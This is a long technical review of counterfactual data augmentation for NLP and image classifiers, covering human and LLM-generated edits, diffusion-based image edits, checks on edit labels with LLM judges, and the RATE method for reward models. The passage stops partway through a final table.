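Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on the same inference edits helps models with text that the crowd workers had not written. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 originals and edits combined, on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 originals alone. On MNLI, the model trained with the edits did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 unedited pairs. It did worse than both when the test added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged.

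Edited copies repeat most of the original's wording, so they add less variety than new examples. The mixture contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. The result also fits Joshi and He's explanation that editors keep making the same few kinds of change.

If an edit is no more useful than a new example, it has to be cheaper. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, work out how much cheaper. Their crowd workers changed up to four words of a BoolQ question, usually to reverse the answer, and produced 17,000 questions from 4,000. The budget *b*, measured in new questions, is

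$$b = C\,(1 + (c-1)\,r)$$

where *C* is the number of groups, *c* is the number of questions in each group (one original and its edits), and *r* is the cost of an edit relative to a new question. An edit cost $0.20, and they assume that a new question costs $0.60, so *r* is a third. A budget of 1,500 then buys 750 groups of four, or 3,000 questions in all. They estimate that RoBERTa would do about 10% better on questions edited by experts and 5% better on a different dataset than if the same money had bought new questions. The gains were nearly as large at *r* = 0.6. At equal cost, the edited data was about as good as new questions on most tests, so the benefit came mainly from having more questions.

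On other tasks, editing may not save time over writing from scratch. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), professional annotators wrote inference hypotheses either from scratch or by editing a sentence already in the text box. Both methods took 3 to 4 minutes for a set of three. The data written from scratch also prepared models better for eight other language tasks. However, editing weakened the links between words and labels that help a model guess the answer, and starting from a copy of the premise largely removed the link between negation and contradiction.

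### Word-swap rules

Once someone has written a word-swap rule, each new example takes almost no effort to make. The standard case is gender swapping, which Kaushik and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. Lu and colleagues (2018) replaced each gendered word with its counterpart, so that "the doctor ran because he is late" became "the doctor ran because she is late", and trained on both versions. The edit preserves the label and is meant to stop a model from associating professions with one gender.

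Their rule didn't change names, so an edited sentence could refer to Peter as "she". Maudslay and colleagues (2019) added pairs of first names to the list. In languages such as Spanish, swapping only the noun can break the grammar, because "el médico cansado" (the tired doctor) has to become "la médica cansada". Zmigrod and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model to work out which other words must change with the noun.

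Rules can change only features that someone can list as pairs of words. Wang and Culotta's antonym swaps, for example, can't make a compliment sarcastic.

### Trained generators

A trained generator can rewrite a whole passage. Style-transfer models, for example, try to change a text's sentiment while keeping its content. Kaushik and colleagues' follow-up compared edits from four of these models with human edits, using four classifiers and reviews or posts from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. Human edits beat an equal number of unedited reviews in all 12 comparisons, while the generated edits did so in only 8 of 48.

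Later generators did better. The one in *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) makes looser edits instead of changing as little as possible. Models trained on its edits beat models trained on crowd workers' edits on most sentiment tests from other sources, although human edits still worked better for human-edited test reviews. In *CREST* (2023), adding generated edits equal to 4% of the IMDb dataset improved accuracy on other sources more than human edits did. When the generated edits reached 85%, accuracy on those sources began to fall.

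### Rewriting a note as another caregiver would have written it

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, edit the writing style of a clinical note's author, a feature that is hard to capture in a list. A hospital sends patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so style helps predict the diagnosis at that hospital but not at another. The ideal training set would contain every patient's note as each caregiver would have written it.

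Simply imitating a caregiver's notes can go wrong. If one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings, an imitator may treat the readings as part of the style and invent them for other patients. Feder and colleagues therefore match patients who have similar medications and lab results. Their main method edits the numerical representation of a note instead of its words:

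$$\hat{x}_i(c) = x_{i,\mathrm{pre}} + (x_j - x_{j,\mathrm{pre}})$$

Here *x*_{i,pre} is an earlier note about patient *i*. Caregiver *c* wrote *x_j*, the discharge summary for a matched patient *j*. The method takes the change between patient *j*'s earlier note and *x_j* and adds it to patient *i*'s earlier note. It assumes that the same caregiver would have changed similar patients' notes by the same amount.

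The main alternative is reweighting, which leaves the notes alone but counts unusual combinations of caregiver and condition more heavily. A note about condition *y* by caregiver *c* gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y, c)}$$

Suppose two caregivers each write 50 notes. One sees 45 patients with pneumonia and 5 with asthma, and the other sees the reverse. Reweighting gives the ten unusual notes a weight of 5 each and the other 90 about 0.56, so ten notes carry half of the total weight. By a standard formula for weighted averages, the 100 notes are worth only about 36 equally weighted ones. Augmentation gives each patient a note in both styles, and all of the notes count equally. It therefore needs fewer samples than reweighting when caregiver and condition are strongly correlated, provided that the generated notes are close to what the caregivers would have written. In simulations,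 augmentation still beat reweighting under strong correlation when the edits moved the spurious features only about a fifth of the intended distance.

Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-III, a large set of hospital records, and tested them on notes from other hospitals. In identifying patients' conditions, their method raised precision (the share of identified conditions that were correct) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of actual conditions found) by more than 8. It also beat reweighting and invariant risk minimization, but it gave no benefit on notes from the original source. Asking a language model for extra notes, without matching patients, helped less than any other method.

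They also tested a version that does rewrite the words, using restaurant reviews in which they had created a correlation between mentioning food and the overall rating. A language model rewrote each review after seeing matched examples that differed in whether they mentioned food. When the correlation changed, accuracy was 64% without edits, 68% with reweighting and 75% with the rewritten reviews. Prompting the model without matched examples reduced accuracy to 62%, below the result without edits.

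### Prompted language models since 2025

Prompting a language model replaces several minutes of a crowd worker's time, and the model can in principle make any change that a prompt can describe, though it doesn't always succeed. In *iFlip* (2026), giving the model feedback on its edit and having it try again nearly doubled the rate of successful label flips compared with a single prompt.

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CoBA*, try to counter several biases at once. Their procedure has four steps.

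1. GPT-4o-mini breaks a text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger", "feels" and "incredibly fresh".
2. Five classifiers trained on the original data each list the five words that matter most to their prediction. Words that most of the classifiers list count as causal, and the rest count as spurious.
3. GPT-4o-mini changes the triples that contain causal words so that the label flips, and keeps those that contain spurious words. The program also swaps gendered words, shuffles the remaining triples and deletes a few.
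4. GPT-4o-mini writes a new text from the result.

The method uses a vote because classifiers disagree about which words matter. In a preliminary comparison of four models on IMDb, fewer than 10% of their top words were common to all four. Adding the edited copies raised BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 95.4% on IMDb and from 82.4% to 91.1% on MNLI. Further pretraining on the edited reviews also reduced gender bias. StereoSet tests how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50 meaning no preference, and the score fell from 58.6 to 51.4.

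The reported gain on human-edited reviews is larger, from 52.3% to 87.2%, but the starting point looks too low, because Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 88.3% on rewritten reviews after training on 19,000 originals and no edits. On IMDb, gender swapping without shuffling lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%, while shuffling without gender swapping raised it to 95.7%, slightly above the full method. One edited review in the paper is labelled positive but complains that "the timeline is screwed up". If that complaint counts as a causal feature, training on the edit teaches the classifier to ignore it.

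Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, use two edited copies of each example. To find out which words matter, they delete one part of speech at a time, such as all the verbs, and measure how much a classifier's accuracy falls. One copy keeps the label and replaces a few unimportant words with a placeholder. The other comes from an OpenAI model, which changes a few important words to flip the label. Training then combines the usual loss with

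$$L = \max(0,\; d(x, x^+) - d(x, x^-) + \alpha)$$

where *d* is the distance between the model's representations of two texts. The loss reaches zero when the original *x* is closer to the label-preserving copy *x*⁺ than to the label-flipped copy *x*⁻ by at least the margin α. The next table shows RoBERTa's average percentage accuracy on text from other sources.

| Training data and method | Sentiment | Inference |
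|---|---|---|
| No edits | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| Human edits, usual loss | 88.9 | 71.6 |
| Model-written edits, usual loss | 89.6 | 68.8 |
| SALAD | 92.2 | 74.5 |

With the usual loss, both kinds of edit helped on sentiment and hurt on inference. On inference, SALAD's full method reversed the drop but ended less than a point above training without edits. A much cruder method, which randomly replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words without trying to flip any label, scored 90.4% on sentiment. This beat human edits with the usual loss, so much of the benefit on sentiment may come from variety of any kind.

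Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, describes the SNLI method that Ravuru and Srivastava cite. It scores each pair of adjacent words *w* by how strongly it predicts a label *l*:

$$\log(\mathrm{count}(w,l)) \cdot \log\frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}$$

The first factor is higher for pairs that occur often with the label, and the second is higher for pairs that make the label more likely than usual. Taking the logarithm of the count keeps very common pairs from dominating. An older score ranked "in the" first for contradiction, while this one ranks "nobody is" first, a pair that appears 1,784 times with that label and never with another.

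GPT-5-mini writes new premises that flip the label, while the hypothesis, which contains the suspicious words, stays the same. For example, "The boys are outside" becomes false when the premise puts their trampoline inside. Two language models must both approve each edit. This produced 14,631 edited pairs. Each round of training uses these pairs and their originals, plus an equal number of SNLI pairs redrawn at random each round.

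ELECTRA-Small, the classifier, labelled both members of a test pair correctly 63.5% of the time before this training and 81.0% afterwards. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%, but it fell to 84.1% when the randomly chosen pairs were left out of training. However, the test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, and there was no test on another dataset. Editing can leave recognisable patterns in text, and Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could often tell edited reviews from originals. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with the way GPT-5-mini edits.

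### Whether larger models still gain

Most of these results come from models with well under a billion parameters. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that using counterfactual augmentation to fine-tune large language models "has received limited attention", and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

*Macro* (2026) reports tests with Gemma3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on two multilingual classification tasks. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples achieved most of the possible improvement. Counterfactual edits from the paper's own generator still helped slightly on both tasks, but edits from a simpler method lowered accuracy by 0.8% on one task and 2.2% on the other. These tests used the original test sets, so they do not show whether the edits would help more on data where a misleading correlation no longer holds.

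*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) addresses that question more directly by testing on human-edited examples. Training on edits written by language models generally improved accuracy on topic classification. On inference, it lowered accuracy in English but raised it in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili when the edits covered several languages.

Researchers also use the method to train language models that grade other models' answers. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes training a small model to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. A language model rewrites each answer so that the verdict should flip, and a second model compares the two versions in both orders. The pair enters the training data only if both comparisons agree with the original label.

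## Making counterfactual images and what models gain from them

Most photographs of swans also show water, so an image classifier can learn to recognise a swan partly by the water around it. *Did Models Sufficient Learn?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain why covering a small part of a photograph can change a classifier's answer when a person would still recognise the bird. A label-preserving edit for this problem keeps the bird and changes its surroundings.

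Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) make such edits in *MaskMedPaint* with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts. They first train it further on the labelled images, with the class names in the prompts. Next they take unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used, paint out the object in each one, and train the model to associate a made-up word with the remaining backgrounds. The model then repaints each training image, except for the object, which is protected by a mask, following a prompt such as "a photo of landbird with target background".

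The method is meant for medical images, where the misleading feature is often hard to describe in words but a clinician can check an edited picture. In one test, surgical rulers appeared mostly next to melanomas and seldom next to benign lesions. A classifier trained on the unedited photographs was right 93.0% of the time on similar photographs and 14.6% of the time on the target set. A score that far below 50% suggests that relying on rulers gave the wrong answer there. Adding the repainted copies raised accuracy on the target set to 34.4%, still worse than chance, and lowered accuracy on the original kind of photograph to 74.6%. Blanking out everything except the lesion did about as well on the target set (38.5%).

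Part of the problem was that the edits often failed. The repainting added a ruler to only 39% of the benign images and removed it from only 47% of the malignant ones. If every malignant original had a ruler and no benign one did, pooling the originals with one edited copy of each would leave rulers in 77% of the malignant images and 20% of the benign ones. A ruler would still be a good clue to malignancy.

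### Separate generators for shape, texture and background

In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, three neural networks each generate one part of a picture. The shape generator draws a mask *m*, which is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. The texture generator covers a whole canvas *f* with the object's surface, and the background generator paints a scene *b* without the object. A fixed formula combines them:

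$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The surface shows inside the mask and the scene shows outside it.

Nobody has to label shapes or textures. All three generators start as copies of BigGAN, a network that can generate a picture of any of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. During training they all receive the same class, say "ostrich", and the same random numbers, and the combined picture has to match the ostrich that BigGAN itself generates from them. One generator could do this alone, with a mask that covers the whole picture or none of it, so the training adds three penalties:

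- The mask must be clearly black or white, and neither empty nor full.
- The texture canvas must resemble a grid of patches cut from the object, which destroys the object's outline.
- A pretrained detector of prominent objects must find as little as possible in the background, so the object gradually shrinks and disappears.

After training, each generator receives its own class. The result might be an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry against an underwater scene, and there are a billion such combinations. The classifier has a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The shape head has to predict the class that the shape generator received, whatever the other two received, so a new texture is a label-preserving edit for this head and a new shape is a label-flipping one. The texture and background heads learn in the same way. On ImageNet, half of the training images are real photographs,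 and the final prediction averages the three heads. Photographs may contain several other shortcuts that these generators don't separate.

The gains were largest on handwritten digits. In one dataset, the textures of each digit and its background depended on the digit's class in the training set but were random in the test set. A classifier trained on the original images scored 10.1%, about chance. Adding counterfactual images raised this to 85.7%, while adding generated images that kept the usual pairings of digit and texture raised it only to 10.4%. A classifier trained with invariant risk minimization scored 11.3% with two training environments and 76.8% with five.

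In the ImageNet experiment, each test picture had the shape of one class and the texture of another. When a classifier named one of those two classes, an ordinary classifier named the shape 21% of the time and the shape head 55%. Overall accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. An earlier approach, training only on photographs repainted in the style of other pictures, named the shape 81% of the time but cut accuracy on ordinary photographs to 60.2%.

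The usual measure of a model's reliance on backgrounds is the gap between its accuracy on objects pasted onto a background typical of their class and on objects pasted onto a random one. Counterfactual training cut this gap from 7.3 points to 3.3. Most of the change came from a drop in accuracy on typical backgrounds, from 86.2% to 83.4%. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, to 80.1%.

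Training the generators took less than 12 hours on one graphics card, because most of the computation had already gone into training BigGAN. But the approach assumes one main object on a separate background, which rules out many medical images. The generated pictures were also not good enough to improve ordinary accuracy.

### Naming the feature in a prompt

A prompt can describe the change to a text-to-image model, so each feature doesn't need a special generator. Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tested this with Stable Diffusion in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*. They varied style with prompts like "a sketch of an elephant", backgrounds by combining objects and scenes at random, and texture by asking for sculptures in particular materials.

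The model can edit an existing photograph by adding noise to it and then removing the noise under the guidance of the prompt, a technique called SDEdit, or it can generate a new picture from pure noise without using the original. Yuan and colleagues compared the two on four datasets, training a classifier on one kind of image (such as photographs) and testing it on the others (such as sketches and cartoons). Average accuracy was 54.8% without generated images, 61.0% with edited ones and 65.9% with new ones. The advantage of new images over edited ones ranged from 0.4 to 8.8 points across the datasets. SDEdit did better on average than two more elaborate editing tools, one that preserves outlines and one trained to follow editing instructions.

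This seems to conflict with the evidence from *Counterfactual Generative Networks* that several variants of one picture train a classifier better than unrelated pictures. The results may differ because those variants always received the new shape or texture, whereas SDEdit sometimes fails to make the requested change. Yuan and colleagues suspect that starting from the original image keeps SDEdit's output too similar to it.

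Generated images may also help because Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous number of images on the web. When the researchers used the same prompts to search its training data and added the images they found, accuracy on PACS was 82.9%, almost the same as with generated images (83.7%). Searching did better than generation on a dataset of household objects, but much worse on the largest dataset. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from having more data of the right kind. The gain doesn't depend on generating the exact style used in the test, since accuracy with SDEdit on PACS fell by less than half a point when the researchers left that style out of the prompts.

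They also tested datasets with a known spurious feature. In celebrity portraits where hair colour was correlated with gender, accuracy on portraits with the link reversed rose from 77.2% to 86.6% with edited images and 90.0% with new ones, while accuracy on ordinary portraits fell by less than a point. The results for backgrounds are harder to interpret. The table gives percentage accuracy, with the gap in points. PixMix is an older method that blends photographs with fractals.

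| Extra training images | Ordinary photographs | Typical background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 86.0 | 73.5 | 12.5 |
| PixMix | 97.0 | 92.0 | 79.8 | 12.2 |
| Edited with SDEdit | 91.9 | 83.0 | 73.3 | 9.6 |
| Edited by instruction | 92.8 | 88.2 | 78.9 | 9.3 |
| Generated anew | 90.1 | 75.8 | 69.6 | 6.2 |

Yuan and colleagues judge methods by the gap between a classifier's accuracy on typical backgrounds and its accuracy on random ones. Training on new images produced the smallest gap, but the classifier was less accurate on random backgrounds than one trained without them. The gap shrank because accuracy on typical backgrounds fell even further. PixMix and editing by instruction were better choices for getting correct answers on unfamiliar backgrounds.

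Discarding the 10%, 25% or 50% of generated images that matched their prompts least well did not consistently improve results. Elaborate prompts did not consistently help either, except on one dataset whose category names were too vague to make good prompts on their own.

### Letting the classifier's mistakes choose the edits

A prompt is useful only if someone already suspects a particular feature. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, let the classifier reveal what it relies on. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, repeats a short loop:

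1. A generator alters a training image until the classifier changes its answer, for example from "not blond" to "blond".
2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If the hair really is blond now, the classifier used the right feature and the program discards the altered image. If the generator only added makeup, the image joins the training set with its old label, "not blond".
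4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

Ordinary validation data usually contains the same misleading correlation, so it can't show when to stop. Bender and colleagues instead track the share of alterations that change the true class. A rising share means the classifier is relying more on the right feature.

One dataset came from a toxicity test in which experts count egg follicles in rat ovaries. The number of cell layers around the egg distinguishes a growing follicle from a dormant one, but growing follicles are also usually bigger, and classifying by size alone is correct for 82% of the images. Before correction, the generator changed the classifier's answer by resizing the follicle, but afterwards it had to change the cells around the egg.

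The next table gives average accuracy across four groups of images (each class with and without the misleading feature). The comparison methods reweight the data or suppress the feature inside the classifier.

| Label | Misleading feature | Before | Best rival | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
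| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour in a tissue sample | Hospital | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle stage | Follicle size | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The competing methods had an advantage because they received perfect labels for the misleading feature. But the loop also benefited from its teacher, which in most of these experiments was an "oracle", a second classifier trained on data without the artificial correlation. Someone with a biased dataset would rarely have such a classifier.

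Bender and colleagues therefore compared teachers on the squares, with a weaker correlation and one round of the loop. The oracle improved the classifier most. A person looking at pairs of images on a screen also improved it, as did an automatic check of whether the change fell inside the causal part of the image. A teacher that decided at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, because it accepted images whose true class had changed and gave them the old label. This shows that wrong verdicts do harm, but the comparison did not test unsteered edits with correct labels. A separate baseline comes closer to that test, and there random alterations by the same kind of diffusion model raised accuracy on the squares only from 51.1% to 54.9%.

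The loop also works when the correlation in the training data is perfect and the data contains no smiling faces without a tag to give extra weight to. However, it depends on a good generator. Bender and colleagues tried three older generators. Two of them did not improve accuracy on the squares, and none improved it on the tissue samples.

### Faster edits, one feature at a time

The best generator in that study, called SCE, needs about 50 seconds of computing per image, because it works in many small steps and each one requires a costly calculation through a diffusion model. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, published a much faster generator in January 2026. A pretrained image model such as CLIP first turns the picture into a list of numbers *z*. A "dictionary" then supplies directions in the space of those numbers, each of which ideally corresponds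 to one feature, such as hair colour. People can supply labelled features for the dictionary, or an algorithm can look for the main directions in which the images vary. An edit is a single step along one direction:

$$z' = z + \delta_k v_k$$

where *v_k* is the direction and *δ_k* is the distance. A diffusion model turns *z′* back into a picture, using a second code from the original to preserve details such as pose and layout.

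The new generator produced 64 edited images per second on the squares and 12 on the portraits, up to 3,200 times as many as SCE. It can also make a separate edit for every direction, so one portrait can yield a copy with different hair, a copy with different makeup and so on. SCE has difficulty making more than two because it prevents new edits from touching regions that earlier ones changed. With the new generator, the loop raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9% on the squares and from 74.3% to 78.3% on blond hair, slightly less than with SCE in both cases.

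*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) improved the method in October. An edit now moves a feature to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, instead of by a fixed distance, which was too short for some images and distorted others. The table shows how much of the gap between the original accuracy and 100% each generator closed, and how many images it made per second.

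| Dataset | SCE: gap closed | New method: gap closed | SCE: images per second | New method: images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 90.6% | 77.0% | 0.02 | 47.8 |
| Blond hair | 23.4% | 35.5% | 0.02 | 14.3 |
| Tissue samples | 22.2% | 35.0% | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The lead on tissue samples is uncertain, since the new method's results varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE ran only once.

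Edits along named directions also save the teacher work. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 edited images for each combination, a teacher who judges every image makes 3,000 decisions, while one who judges each direction from a page of before-and-after pairs makes 10. Judging whole directions did no worse on the squares, but on blond hair it lowered the share of the gap closed from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions did not separate the features as cleanly.

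Bender and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler alternative, deleting a direction known to be misleading from *z*, with a linear classifier that reads *z* directly. Deletion closed 22.6% of the gap on blond hair, while training on edited images closed 70.6%. They attribute the difference to the pretrained model storing the same feature in several directions, so that deleting one leaves the others in place, while editing an image changes all of them together.

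The October version can also search for unsuspected shortcuts. It takes a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, selects those that seem to affect the classifier, and makes the edits. It then ranks the directions by how many finished pictures both change the classifier's answer and show the intended change when CLIP processes them again. Judging by the numbers alone, one direction seemed to change the answer for 309 images, but only 4 passed the check on finished pictures.

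In a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, the search ranked the jet of water first, a shortcut that had been planted deliberately. In one that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, it found a shortcut that earlier work had not reported, a view down the rail tracks. One round of correction raised the second classifier's average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the error. The evidence is slight, though, because the classifier had misjudged only 2 of the 45 cars shown with tracks. Many of the edits also rearranged the whole scene when they should only have added or removed rails.

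### Replacing the regions a classifier relies on

Chen and colleagues' method, from November 2025, doesn't need a teacher. It divides a picture into regions and looks for a small set whose removal changes the classifier's answer. For a picture of a robin, it takes the wrong class with the highest score, say "heron". It then builds the set one region at a time, choosing the region that best meets two conditions: the picture should look more like a heron to the classifier without the set, and the set on its own should still look like a robin. When the score for "heron" is high enough, the program fills the chosen regions with background from other pictures and keeps the label "robin". Plain black patches would be easier to make, but the classifier could learn to use them as a new shortcut.

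The regions may show the lake behind a swan or the swan's head. The method therefore removes causal features as well as spurious ones, and relies on the rest of the picture being enough to identify the bird. This can push the classifier to use more of the evidence, which may explain why ordinary accuracy rose. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP rose from 89.5% to 91.1%, and from 60.9% to 62.6% on artistic renderings of the same kinds of object. On the full 1,000 classes, the gains were only 0.6 and 0.3 points.

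The regions have to be chosen well. When Chen and colleagues chose them with a cruder technique based on the classifier's gradients, accuracy fell to 89.1%, lower than with no edits.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who names the feature | What changes | Main cost | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked repainting | A person or program marks the object | Everything outside the object | Further training of a diffusion model | Skin lesions in the target set: 14.6% to 34.4% |
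| Separate generators | The designer, in advance | Shape, texture or background | Up to 12 hours on one graphics card | Random backgrounds: 78.9% to 80.1% |
| Text-to-image model | Whoever writes the prompt | Anything a prompt can describe | 3 to 5 generated images per original | Unfamiliar image styles: 54.8% to 65.9% |
| Knowledge distillation loop with SCE | The classifier's mistakes, judged by a teacher | Whatever changes the answer | About 50 seconds and one verdict per image | Blond hair: 23% of the gap closed |
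| The same loop with dictionary edits | A dictionary, judged by a teacher | One direction at a time | A pretrained decoder, then up to 48 images per second | Blond hair: 35.5% of the gap closed |
| Region replacement | The classifier, with no teacher | The regions it relies on most | Many runs of the classifier per image | 100 ImageNet classes: 89.5% to 91.1% |

Only the two blond-hair results come from the same test. The large gain for text-to-image models, for instance, came from tests on unfamiliar picture styles, and the same models gave mixed results on random backgrounds.

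## Checking that an edit changed only what it should

The edit failed in more than half of the repainted skin images, which kept a ruler it should have removed or lacked one it should have added. Anyone comparing the pictures could see this, but other faults are harder to spot. An edit can change the chosen feature but leave the copy with the wrong label, change other features too, leave signs in the text that it was edited, or carry over a bias from the original data.

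### The label is no longer right

Some label-flipping edits change too little. A review that now praises the acting but still complains about the ending is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. Edits meant to preserve the label can also alter the meaning. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava's generator removed a negation word by changing "never" to "rarely", which arguably changed what could be inferred from the sentence.

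In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models get the label right when they edit text. Five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited news articles, sentences from film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs, using two prompting methods. Ninety English speakers then labelled 45 edits for each combination of model, method and dataset. The correct label had flipped in 62% to 87% of the news edits, 42% to 73% of the film review edits and all of the SNLI edits.

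Other evidence casts doubt on the perfect score for inference. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* that language models had more trouble flipping labels for inference than for sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues also had to discard a larger share of their human edits for inference than for film reviews. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

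Some published "label flip rates" measure how often an edit changes a classifier's prediction. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, 43% to 51% of the English inference edits changed the prediction. This rate helps explain the classifier, but it doesn't show how many edits needed a new label.

Human review is expensive, so many pipelines use a language model as the judge. Wang and colleagues compared 15 judge models with their human annotators on how often edits flipped the label, and even the best judge was off by 22.8 percentage points on average. For one set of edits by the largest Llama model, people found a flipped label in 64% of the news edits, 42% of the sentiment edits and 100% of the inference edits. Microsoft's Phi-4's figures were 64%, 85% and 77%. (The paper describes its differences as the judge's rate minus the human rate, but that would put some judges above 100%, so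 the Phi-4 figures assume the reverse.) Phi-4 would have let many bad sentiment edits into the training data and thrown out good inference edits. Its news figure matched the human one, but the comparison covers only totals, so errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the generator and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each dataset, were among the most accurate models on ordinary examples but among the worst judges of edits. Wang and colleagues suspect that exposure to the dataset biased these two models. A fine-tuned classifier may also have learned the shortcut that the edits are meant to break, and so would keep giving edited examples their old label.

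Nguyen and colleagues also found that language models asked to judge mislabelled edits had a strong tendency to agree with the labels given. GPT-4 did this less but strongly preferred its own edits, possibly because its safety training kept harmful content out of them. One precaution is to hide the intended label from the judge. Another is to use a judge from a different model family than the generator, as Ravuru and Srivastava do.

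A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits that the judge, Qwen3-32B, had accepted. The label was still right in 94 and the unwanted pattern was gone in 98. On a harder test, 1,350 inference examples from a dataset chosen for human disagreement, the same judge accepted 72.7% of the correct labels and rejected 84.1% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if 80% of a generator's edits have the right label, about 5% of the accepted edits will have wrong labels, rising to about 18% if only half do. In both cases the judge also rejects more than a quarter of the correctly labelled edits.

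Some errors can be caught without a judge. The most common fault reported in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* was "copy-paste", where the model returns the original text, and a simple comparison of the output with the original will catch it. A language detector will catch most answers in the wrong language. The other two recurring faults, clumsy negation and inconsistency, have to be checked by a reader.

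### Other features moved too

A language model asked to make "Send me the report" more polite might write "Could you please send me the report when you have a moment? Thank you." The request is more polite, but it has also grown from 4 words to 14. A model trained to prefer the second version may learn to prefer longer text rather than more polite text.

In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Nguyen and colleagues found that language models struggle to keep their edits small, and that larger models aren't necessarily better at it. When a 7-billion-parameter model edited English sentences classified by topic, the edited sentences had an average similarity of 0.85 to the originals, where 1 is the maximum. A 70-billion-parameter model's edits averaged 0.62, and they changed the classifier's prediction slightly less often.

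If someone can name the features an edit should preserve, a program can measure them before and after the edit. Ravuru and Srivastava already had a line of code for each pattern, so on CivilComments they could require an edit to remove one pattern and preserve the others. With their looser procedure, which removed several patterns together, interjections had appeared to raise BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the edits removed only interjections. They acknowledge that no edit can hold every other property of a text fixed.

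Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with side effects that nobody has listed. Their method estimates how strongly a reward model, which scores answers, responds to a chosen feature. A language model that rewrites text has habits, such as correcting typos whatever the instruction. Comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effect of those habits with the effect of the feature. Reber and colleagues therefore have the model rewrite the rewrite, restoring the feature, and compare the two rewrites. For an original *y* that has the feature, the two estimates are

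$$\text{single rewrite: } R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

$$\text{RATE: } R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

where *R* is the score, Re(*y*, 0) is a rewrite without the feature, and the 1 marks a rewrite that puts it back. The final estimate is an average over many texts.

To test this, they took film reviews that began with a vowel and added typos to up to 30% of the words. They then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel, which should make no difference to the score. One misspelled review began with "It" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great", had no typos and scored −5.6. The second rewrite changed the opening back to "It", still without typos, and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores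 to reviews that open with a vowel. The RATE estimate compares the two rewrites and gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the typos increased, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60. Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several leading reward models. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did, so some of the "length bias" people attribute to reward models may come from how they measure it.

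The side effects cancel only if they are the same, on average, in both directions and add to the score separately from the chosen feature. The polite request breaks the first condition if the model adds words to be polite and cuts them to be blunt. For example, a reward model might give 1 point for politeness, 0.5 for the extra length and 2 for correct spelling.

| Version | Polite | Longer | Spelled correctly | Score |
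|---|---|---|---|---|
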